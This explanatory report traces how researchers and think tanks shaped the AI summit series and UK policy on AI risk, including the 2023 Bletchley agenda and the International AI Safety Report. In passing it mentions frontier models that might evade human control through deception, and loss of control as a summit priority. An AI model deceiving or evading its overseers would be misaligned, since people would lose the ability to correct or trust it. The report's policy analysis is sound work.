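# How universities and think tanks inform government AI summits and policy on AI risk

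## The summits, the research organisations and the ways research reaches policy

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland is to host the next meeting, in Geneva, in 2027. Over the same period, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have been developing their own policies on AI risk.

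Ministers and diplomats make the decisions in both settings. Few of them can judge unaided whether a new AI system would help somebody build a biological weapon, or whether a test for this is any good, so they turn to people who study such questions. Many of those people work at universities and at think tanks, which are organisations outside government that do research to inform policy (some belong to universities). They supply governments with definitions, reviews of the evidence, draft wording and sometimes staff. Listing these contributions is much easier than saying how often they changed what a government did.

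### The summit series

The British government called the first summit to discuss frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The first of its five published objectives was a shared understanding of the risks, and the others concerned international collaboration, what developers should do about safety, joint research, and the good that AI might do. On the opening day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries then backed a review of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UK presented its new AI Safety Institute. The review became the International AI Safety Report, and the institute has since been renamed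 the AI Security Institute (AISI).

The Seoul summit followed six months later. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen technology companies also made voluntary safety commitments. The hosts had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and some observers complained that this blurred the focus on safety. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an Indian defence think tank's review of the summit series, treats the complaint as fair.

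In Paris the French hosts turned further towards economic opportunity. The closing text was a "statement" rather than a "declaration", and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. MP-IDSA judged that it gave AI safety only weak recognition. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, saw New Delhi as continuing the move away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions, even though India was the first host from the Global South and spoke a good deal about democratising the technology. The Swiss have tried to combine safety and innovation in one slogan. They have also appointed a scientist, Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the CERN physics laboratory, as their delegate for the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

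| Date | Host | Official theme | Approximate attendance | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI safety | 100 to 150 | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 19 countries represented | Seoul Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI action | Over 1,000 | Joint statement |
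| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI impact | 600,000 recorded | Summit declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Bridging Innovation and Trust | Still to come | Still to come |

The attendance figures are hard to compare. The British government counted about 150 representatives at Bletchley, while Alanoca and Okolo give 100. The Seoul entry comes from the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* and counts countries rather than people, though more countries than that signed the ministers' statement. New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, and Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) gives its length as five days, compared with two for each of the others. We can therefore infer little from the jump to 600,000 about how many people took part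 in the governments' talks.

The changes of theme matter more for researchers. Those who studied how people might lose control of advanced AI were working on the central subject of the Bletchley meeting. By New Delhi, they had to find a place on an agenda about development and national AI capacity, even though the quality of their research had not changed.

### Who the researchers are and who pays them

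University centres do research, train students and publish in journals and at conferences, usually with a mix of university money, public grants and philanthropy. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge is named after the charitable trust whose grant set it up. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley began in 2016 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Academics at such centres have more freedom to choose their own questions than most others in this field, though they can only pursue the ones that somebody will fund.

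Independent think tanks write for officials and try to publish while a decision is still open. The Brookings Institution in Washington describes its backers as "a diverse array of funders" and states in its publications that the views are the authors' alone. In London, the Ada Lovelace Institute gets its core money from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity. "Independent" here means that no government runs the organisation, so readers still need to consider who its donors are. The term "think tank" also covers government-funded bodies such as MP-IDSA, which is funded by India's Ministry of Defence. Its review of the summits recommends outcomes that fit India's strategic interests.

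National academies are older organisations that elect distinguished scholars as fellows. The Royal Society covers the natural sciences, and the British Academy covers the humanities and social sciences. Their standing adds weight to reports and meetings, and both hosted discussions before the Bletchley summit. The British government funds much of their work, mostly research grants that the academies distribute, but the fellows choose new members and officers themselves.

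Government institutes also employ researchers and publish research, but they are not independent of government. AISI belongs to a British ministry, and the government described its purpose as building public-sector capability for testing AI systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments wanted a different emphasis. A British minister who cites AISI in support of British policy is relying on another part of the government, not on outside researchers, though AISI's technical findings may still be sound.

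### When experts persuade governments

Political scientists have a standard account of why governments listen to experts. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, Haas (1992) described an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what in their field, standards for deciding whether a claim is valid, and a practical policy project. A campaign group might share the values and the project, but on this account experts also have agreed ways of finding out that they are wrong, and they base their policy goals on what they know.

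The mechanism starts when governments don't understand a problem well enough to judge how serious it is. One of Haas's examples is the possible threat to the ozone layer in the 1980s. Governments could not assess it from political experience, and raw measurements would not have helped much. They needed someone to explain how the process worked and what would probably follow from acting or waiting. Whoever gives that explanation helps determine what a government takes its interests to be, since a state with no view about ozone has no position to defend in a negotiation. If the experts then get jobs in ministries and international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem can outlast the crisis that first brought them in.

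Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, retells some of the cases that made the idea of epistemic communities well known. American arms control experts developed ideas that became part of the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Specialists in services such as banking and transport persuaded governments to include them in world trade talks, before governments spoke of services as trade. Once governments had accepted that idea, the specialists' influence faded.

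Haas himself acknowledged a limit to experts' influence, citing a study in his collection on the economic settlement after the Second World War. Specialists in that case could agree only on matters outside the main political fights. Cross reviews critics who doubt that experts have the easy access to decision-makers that the theory tends to assume, or who suspect experts of pursuing their own careers and national loyalties. Some add that experts who want results have to join political coalitions and bargain like everyone else, which makes it unclear whether their knowledge is what influences policy.

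So the useful question is when such communities persuade. Cross grouped the findings of earlier scholars under five headings. She did not test them herself. She condensed a list that another political scientist, Anthony Zito, had compiled from separate studies, many of them about the environment or European integration, so the conditions are best taken as well-informed hypotheses. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, turned them into a checklist for AI researchers. In his wording, experts are more likely to persuade when:

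1. the issue is uncertain and politically salient;
2. they have access to decision-makers and understand them and the other players;
3. the field has what Cross calls policy coherence, which means respected numbers to point to, a technical or natural system rather than a purely social one, and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions;
4. they try to influence an early or technocratic phase of the process, before the terms of debate have set;
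5. they are credible, and more united and surer of their aims than their competitors.

Belfield thought that all five broadly favoured the AI community as it stood in 2020. The issue was new, complicated and increasingly political. Researchers could get meetings with senior people in companies and governments, and they had correctly anticipated the positions of national delegations during international talks on autonomous weapons. There were good data on how often AI systems made mistakes or showed bias, though none on the humanitarian effects of weapons not yet deployed. The researchers had also started early. A conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures, and Belfield links that year's activism to the ethical principles and national strategies that followed. Finally, the researchers seemed more cohesive than the people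 who wanted the issue dropped. He expected their opportunity to influence policy to shrink, but not disappear, as the subject lost its novelty and became more partisan.

Belfield's conclusions warrant caution because he worked at a Cambridge research centre that belonged to the community he was assessing, and he had no comparison group of experts who met the conditions and failed. His "AI community" includes campaigners and technology workers as well as researchers, a much looser definition than Haas's. In the same paper, he also attributes some of the community's successes to the scarcity of AI engineers, whom companies could not risk losing. When Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2018 after some 3,000 employees protested, the employees' ability to quit may have mattered more than their expertise.

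The first condition has held up well since then. Uncertainty about AI has hardly shrunk, and heads of government now attend summits on it. The fifth condition looks weakest. In 2020 Belfield found agreement that companies and governments should take the social and military effects of AI seriously, but people can agree on that while wanting opposite policies. At Bletchley, where governments did take the subject seriously, participants disagreed over which risks should come first. MP-IDSA reports that researchers are split over whether developers should release powerful models openly, with one side fearing misuse and the other fearing that a few companies would control the technology. If Cross is right about cohesion, one would expect researchers to have had more success getting AI risk onto the agenda than settling what governments did about it.

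### Three ways of using research

Even governments that pay close attention to research may use it in very different ways. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Carol Weiss (1979) drew on years of work with the American government to describe seven ways policymakers use research. Later writers have mostly used three, which are enough here. The examples that follow are invented.

Research use is instrumental when the research changes a decision. Suppose a ministry plans to give AI companies thirty days to report a serious accident. A university team then shows that most companies overwrite the relevant logs after two weeks, so the ministry cuts the deadline to ten days.

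Conceptual use of research changes how people see a problem, though it may not affect any particular decision. For example, officials at a finance ministry might see chatbots in banking as a consumer complaints issue until they read a think tank paper on what would happen if a dozen banks relied on the same AI model and it failed. Even if no rules changed that year, the officials would then see chatbots as a financial stability issue and begin inviting the central bank to their meetings.

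In symbolic use, policymakers decide first and then use research to justify the decision. For example, a minister promises on television to ban AI companions for children, and her staff then look for a study that supports the ban and quote it in the press release. The study may be excellent, but it had no part in the decision.

Conaway, whose career has spanned research and education policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. She cites an earlier remark of Weiss's that officials turn to research mainly to get their bearings on a problem. That is plausible for AI too, because so many officials have had to learn the subject from scratch. But Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, reports the objection that "conceptual" and "symbolic" are catch-all categories, and almost any report an official has opened could count as having shaped somebody's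 thinking. One report can also serve all three purposes for different readers in the same institution.

### From problem to decision

Policymaking can be divided into four steps: identifying a problem, gathering evidence about it, drafting options and making a decision. Researchers can contribute to any of the first three. Governments make the decision, although researchers who have taken government jobs may be present when they do.

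Real decisions seldom follow the links in order. *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) criticises the picture of an individual decision-maker who starts with a question, searches for research, weighs it up and applies it. The Bletchley summit did not fit that picture either. The British government published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October 2023, and countries agreed a declaration about those risks on 1 November. They backed the full scientific review only on 2 November, so it could inform later summits but not the declaration.

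## How researchers helped set the agenda of the first summit

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems a government or summit will discuss, and in what terms. The British government wrote down its view of AI risk in March 2023 and again that autumn. The two versions differ a great deal, so it is easy to date the change in the British agenda but harder to say who caused it.

### From the white paper to the summit

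In late March 2023 the UK government published a white paper setting out its plans for regulating AI. Existing regulators would apply a few general principles in their own fields, at first without any new legal duty to do so. The government wanted better evidence before it decided on legislation, and it agreed with a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, that rushing to regulate could stifle innovation. A box about a proposed central unit for monitoring AI risks included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk.

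Researchers who worked on the subject welcomed even this. In a response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, one researcher called the sentence encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on the new unit. So the idea had reached officials before most of that spring's publicity, but they had given it little prominence.

On 22 March, a week before the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest experiments. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* of a race towards "God-like AI" that could destroy humanity. That month the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce's early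 purpose was largely to build Britain's capability in them.

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the companies agreed to work with the taskforce. Six days later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by all three company heads, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

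The government announced the summit in early June, when Sunak visited Washington to meet President Biden. SheCanCode's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the announcement, which includes a sentence about the experts who had issued their warning the week before. That sentence is the most direct public link between an expert statement and the summit, but it is weak evidence that one caused the other. Sunak had talked about existential threats before the statement appeared. Officials writing a press release would also want to cite eminent people whatever had prompted the decision, so the citation could be purely symbolic, in Weiss's terms.

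Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a body that would now lead research on AI safety, with the speed and delegated authority of the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. The government named the summit's venue on 24 August in *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023). In September it renamed Hogarth's team the Frontier AI Taskforce and set out what the summit would cover.

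*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official introduction to the meeting, gives two priorities. One is misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack or cyberattack. The other is loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their intentions. Within about six months, a risk that officials had mentioned in a text box had become one of the two main subjects of an international summit.

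### Where "frontier AI" came from

Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) traces the use of "frontier" for powerful AI models back to 2018. It objects to the word because Americans have used talk of new frontiers to excuse land grabs and exploitation. In May 2023 the statement from Downing Street used the word loosely, in the phrase "the next technological frontier". By 8 June the government was promising that the summit would consider AI risks "including frontier systems", according to Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

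A month later, 24 researchers tried to turn the word "frontier" into a category that regulators could use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception.

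They gave three reasons why such models needed their own rules. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development, and developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use. Models can also spread quickly, for instance when a developer releases one openly. The group therefore proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report on the development of such models, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough to put into law.

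The paper's six lead authors included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. Three of the other four worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In total, eight authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another AI developer. The rest came mainly from universities and think tanks, with two from a law firm. According to a note in the paper, the authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim.

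The government's definition, published that autumn, depended only on how a model compared with the best of its day, so the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard qualified immediately, whether or not they were dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model then in use appeared dangerous enough to count, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

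Under a relative definition, a model leaves the frontier when better ones arrive, even though it is as capable as before. Officials excluded foundation models below the frontier from the summit's scope, along with low-risk narrow systems, which perform one task or a small set of tasks. They included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as some models for bioengineering. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow systems out because they thought more targeted rules would suit such systems better.

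Officials had clearly not just copied the July paper. In the introduction to the summit, the UK government acknowledged building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors" but named none of them. This wording suggests that the idea came from the circle of researchers and companies the July paper's authors belonged to, but does not show that the paper itself was the source.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, treats "frontier AI models" as the central term of the 2023 summit and "general-purpose AI" as playing a similar role in the EU's AI Act. Because the summit's subject was defined as "frontier" AI, a simple program that unfairly denied people loans fell outside its scope, however many people it harmed.

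### The discussion paper and its reviewers

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper of 25 October, set out what frontier AI could do and what might go wrong. Its definition of the term cites the government's own introduction to the summit in a footnote, so readers cannot trace the term further back from there.

Eight outside experts commented on the paper. They included Bengio, Paul Christiano, who worked on keeping advanced AI under control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. They also included Sara Hooker, who had co-written the July paper on regulation, and Irene Solaiman, who had given feedback on it. The government said the paper did not represent the reviewers' views and that they had "only provided comments for consideration".

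Without those comments, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers changed. The published text reads as though people with different views had reviewed it. The UK government reported that many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, that others feared a permanent catastrophe, and that some considered the whole subject a distraction from present harms. It also noted that studies of biological weapons risk had not yet compared AI models with existing tools such as web search, so nobody knew how much extra help the models gave. Careful officials might have added these qualifications unprompted.

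The paper, which the government described as focusing on evidence for risks, was not a balanced review. The government concluded that the risks needed more research. Outsiders also could not check some of the material, since the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists intelligence assessments among the sources.

The October paper came too late to set the agenda. Officials had announced the summit's focus on misuse and loss of control in September, and the paper explained that choice. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to comments on the white paper, ministers later credited the October paper and related work from the Government Office for Science with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on assessing the science of AI safety.

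### What the consultation could change

Before the summit, the government ran what it called an inclusive public dialogue. It held four official events, with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on 11 October; the British Academy on 12 October; techUK, a trade association for technology companies, on 17 October; and the Royal Society on 25 October. Officials and their partners added more events because demand was high. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the dialogue, counts 24 events and hundreds of participants. Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution also took part, and officials met separately with think tanks, investors and company heads. Ministers attended most of the events.

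In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Cambridge professor Gina Neff (2023) describes the day at the Royal Society, where she joined a minister, the head of Britain's main research funding agency and scientists from many fields to think about how AI might endanger science itself. In an afternoon workshop, graduate students tested whether they could get AI models to produce false claims about climate change and COVID-19. Neff thought AI safety was neither purely technical nor only a matter for the future, because workers and employers were already dealing with it. She had a minister's attention only a week before the summit, on the day the discussion paper came out.

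According to the UK government, participants broadly agreed with the risks it had chosen and added many others, including deepfakes, fraud, job losses, discrimination and autonomous weapons. Some argued that technical fixes would fail unless they took account of how people and institutions use AI. Some also worried that complicated rules would benefit the largest companies, which can afford to comply.

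Later events most clearly matched the request for better evidence. The summary calls for a "synthesised assessment of the globally available evidence base" and adds that the UK would be well placed to lead it. On 2 November, the countries at Bletchley backed what became the International AI Safety Report, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The summary does not clearly show that academics and others asked for the review they got. Some participants called directly for a better picture of the risks. Officials inferred a wider need from the range of views and from how often people admitted that they were unsure. The summary proposes a synthesised assessment but does not attribute the idea to anyone. The government last updated the summary on 31 October, two days before the countries made their agreement. Diplomats had probably done much of the work on the proposal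 by then, so the consultation may have given them support for an existing plan.

The UK government also warned readers of the document that a view could appear because several participants held it or because one had said something useful, and that participants "were not required to provide evidence behind claims and views". That is a reasonable way to run a discussion, since people can raise a worry before anyone has studied it. But it means the summary only records what people said and is not evidence that the risks they named are real. Readers also cannot tell whether a view came from an experienced specialist or from someone new to AI.

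The consultation came too late to choose the summit's subject. The government had published its five objectives before the events started, and it had fixed the scope before the Alan Turing Institute hosted the first of the four official ones. The participants could still affect how ministers talked about AI and what the government did after the summit.

### The groups that objected

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and some academics signed it. NEN's *Experts convene for day one of first global AI Safety Summit* includes the full text.

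The signatories said the meeting focused too much on "speculation" about remote existential risks, when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision, being refused fair treatment on loans, or living under biometric surveillance. They also objected that companies were helping to write the rules for the frontier systems they built, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say.

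These complaints need separate answers, because a summit could discuss frontier AI with trade unions well represented, or unfair dismissal by algorithm with only company executives present. But the signatories connected the two by arguing that a wider group would have given ministers a fuller picture of the risks.

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government denied that it was playing down bias, misinformation or mass automation by focusing on frontier AI. It considered these problems better addressed through work already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and through each country's own policies, which in Britain meant the white paper. Tech Monitor reported that the department in charge also justified the focus on frontier AI by citing the severity of the possible harm and the speed of development.

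Avoiding duplication is a good reason to keep a short diplomatic meeting narrow, but a weaker answer to somebody who has lost a job because of an algorithm. The white paper had asked regulators to apply its principles without giving them new powers, so the government was sending the critics to a process that might not help them much.

On participation, officials pointed to the 24 events and said that useful discussion required a summit of around 100 people. The invitees included a few research organisations outside industry, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. All of this is compatible with the letter's claim that civil society had only a "selective and limited" role, because far fewer people had been able to influence the choice of subject over the summer than the many who were able to comment in October.

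Britain's four national academies were more conciliatory. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences welcomed the progress made at Bletchley. They accepted that longer-term risks, including existential ones, were important. They also insisted that governments must deal with near-term risks, that AI was a matter for the humanities and social sciences as well as engineering, and that the public should be involved from the start.

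The academies agreed with the letter's signatories about present harms but would not dismiss existential risk as speculation. Two of the four had hosted official events before the summit, which may help explain their friendlier tone. The academies also offered to supply experts for future work, and organisations that hope to advise a government have a reason to avoid harsh criticism of its summit.

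### Who changed the agenda

A much-discussed Politico article of September 2023 attributed the summit's agenda mainly to people connected with effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford and tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The article described links of funding, ideas and staff between the movement and several of the researchers and organisations advising the government. Its strongest detail was that CLTR, according to a memo from the think tank, had presented the July paper on frontier regulation at 10 Downing Street to senior officials and the prime minister's special advisers on AI.

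This would explain the new agenda's content well. Officials with little time needed a definition, a list of dangers and some policy ideas, and these researchers had all of them ready. The presentation also seems to have come between the summit's announcement in June and the publication of its scope in September, when outside advice could have made a difference.

The timing of the government's wider change of mind is harder to explain in this way. Belfield, who identifies as an effective altruist, told Politico that groups like his had petitioned the government for years. He doubted they had got any better at it and thought instead that the world had got worse. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the white paper, likewise listed growing concern about large-scale AI risks among the developments since March. The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced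 its policy. It also did not adopt everything in the July paper. Licensing, the paper's most far-reaching option, was not among the results of the summit.

The companies' influence fits the early dates better. Their heads met Sunak about two weeks before he announced the summit, and existential threats were on the meeting's agenda. The companies also stood to gain from the focus on frontier AI. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that it made them seem indispensable, since only they were building such models. Attention to future systems could also distract from problems with the ones they were already selling, and a licensing scheme might keep out smaller competitors.

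Still, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask governments to test its most important products. The published statement from the May meeting does not show who raised existential threats. Sunak may have asked about them because he had read about them in the newspapers.

The companies and the think tanks are also difficult to separate, because they wrote the July paper together. Open Philanthropy, the funder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, rejected the suggestion that the movement served the companies' interests. Its spokesman said that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the organisations it funded supported strong regulation against industry's wishes. Both accounts could be partly right, because researchers and companies can agree that frontier models deserve special attention but disagree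 about what governments should do with them.

Both accounts give Sunak a small role, although he decided to hold the summit. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported on 12 June that he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, thought the effort suggested that Sunak was thinking about his legacy. Gill also noted in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that, after Brexit, offering a more flexible alternative to the EU had appeal.

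Sunak's ambitions explain why there was a summit, why Britain hosted it and why it happened so fast. They may also partly explain its subject. International bodies were already working on bias and misinformation, so a prime minister who wanted to lead would have done better with a topic nobody else had claimed. But another unclaimed topic might have served him just as well, so his ambitions alone don't explain why officials chose misuse and loss of control.

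Most plausibly, Sunak wanted a summit, the companies and the spring's publicity persuaded him that advanced AI was an urgent enough reason to hold one, and researchers had the greatest effect on how officials then defined the subject. The public record is consistent with this account, but also with others.

Internal papers could settle the question. Minutes of the meeting on 24 May would show whether the companies proposed a summit or a focus on frontier models. Advice to Sunak from the next two weeks might show that he chose to host a summit before he had a subject for it, which would strengthen the case that his own ambitions led to it. The most useful evidence of the think tanks' influence would be the successive drafts of the summit's scope between June and September, together with the date of CLTR's presentation. If the drafts already included misuse and loss of control before CLTR came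 to Downing Street, those priorities cannot have come from its presentation, although officials might have picked up the same ideas from earlier work. If the priorities first appeared soon afterwards, with notes citing the July paper, the case that the think tanks influenced the agenda would be much stronger.

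## The International AI Safety Report and other scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report began as the scientific review that countries backed at Bletchley. It is much easier to study than the private advice behind the first summit's agenda, which left little public record. The report has written rules, and each edition lists the people who worked on it, so outsiders can see who writes the text and who has final authority over it.

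### How researchers write the report

Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the review. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Before his appointment, he had warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which is the most disputed risk. Under the principles the UK government published in February 2024, he has ultimate responsibility for the report and makes the final decisions about its scope, writers and wording.

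The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 writers: Bengio, two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 others. Many came from universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Princeton. Others worked at think tanks and research groups, including GovAI and CLTR, whose staff had helped write the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation. Unlike that paper, the 2026 edition lists no affiliations with AI developers among its writers.

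Specialists comment on early drafts of the parts in their field. The team then sends a combined draft to a wider set of reviewers, including senior advisers. In 2026 these advisers were 24 prominent researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who had also commented on the British discussion paper. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and about 30 civil society and research organisations also reviewed the 2026 draft.

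Governments comment through the Expert Advisory Panel. They and a few international bodies nominate its members, some of whom are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser, and others academics. According to the UK government's official list of the members, titled *International AI Safety Report*, they advise Bengio and are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. A government can request a change through its nominee but cannot insist on it. OpenAI and senior advisers can also request changes but not insist on them. The writers consider all the comments and use those they find appropriate.

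The secretariat runs the process. In 2026 it had nine people from AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

The finished report lists its reviewers but not their comments, so readers cannot tell which objections the writers accepted. GovAI, CLTR, the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and the French non-profit SaferAI are all listed as reviewers and also employed some of the writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the outside review less independent than the long list of reviewers suggests.

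The principles also require the writers to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. This probably helps keep governments involved. China and the EU, for example, regulate AI very differently, but both can nominate someone to comment on whether a safety test is reliable. In practice, the line between describing evidence and making recommendations is blurred, because a chapter on managing risk has to describe some methods as better supported than others. IISD, a sustainable development institute that covers international negotiations, reported that the 2026 edition "recommends layering multiple approaches".

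The UK government's procedural notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) asks the report's writers to try to reach a consensus and to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. If they can't reach a consensus, they can record dissenting views.

### The editions and the governments behind them

Britain originally planned to publish an interim report and a full report in 2024. The interim report came out in May, just before the Seoul summit, but the full report was delayed until January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter Key Updates followed in late 2025. The second, published as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reviewed research on ways to manage AI risk. The next full edition appeared about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

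| Edition | Published | Experts credited | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 or 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

For January 2025, Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* gives a figure of 96 experts, while the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives 100. That edition ran to 298 pages. In the 2026 edition, the list of references begins on page 157.

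The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects. Bengio and his team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. But they kept a section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, as well as scenarios and forecasts that use new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

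Press releases tend to exaggerate what governments have agreed to. *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, a UK government press release, says the interim report had the support of "over 30 nations", while the UK AI Safety Institute counted 30 countries plus the EU and the UN. In both counts, "support" mostly meant nominating someone to the panel. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

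The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, Bengio confirmed, although the January 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce. He said that American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts but chose not to sign the final version. They may have objected to the content, or they may have been retreating from international agreements in general. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

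Every other country that had nominated a panel member for the previous edition stayed, including China. The report lost little American expertise, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton still helped to write it. The political loss was larger, because many of the leading AI developers are American and the US government, which has the most direct power over them, no longer backs the report.

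### Biological weapons in successive editions

The findings on biological weapons are one example of how the report's findings have changed. Making such a weapon requires knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. The International AI Safety Report has tried to establish how much of the knowledge an AI model could provide.

By May 2024, a few researchers had compared AI models with web search, a comparison the British discussion paper had noted was missing. Bengio's team wrote in the interim report that some experts were concerned, but that the team had found no strong evidence that current models made it easier to obtain a pathogen than the internet already did. There were few studies, and the team did not rule out a larger threat from future models.

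By January 2025, a model in new tests had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access did, and one developer had raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. The International AI Safety Report still said that a real attack would take substantial resources and expertise. It also warned that a full assessment was difficult because much of the relevant research was classified.

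In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that concern had grown. Models now matched or beat experts on some relevant tests, such as finding the fault in a virology procedure. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

This change is smaller than a move from "no" to "yes", because "we found no strong evidence of danger" and "we could not rule out danger" can both be true of the same model. The models got better at biology, but the burden of proof also shifted. The 2024 report looked for proof that models helped attackers, whereas the 2026 report said that companies could no longer show that their models were harmless.

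The reports also changed how they presented disagreement. The interim report described the danger as a concern of some experts. Later editions put more weight on test results and the gaps in them, so a sceptic could argue about whether a model that scored well on a virology test would help anyone in a real laboratory, which is a more useful argument for a government to follow. But the 2026 finding relies heavily on tests that companies ran on their own products, and a company might add safeguards out of caution or concern for its reputation as well as because of the evidence.

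### What governments have done with the report

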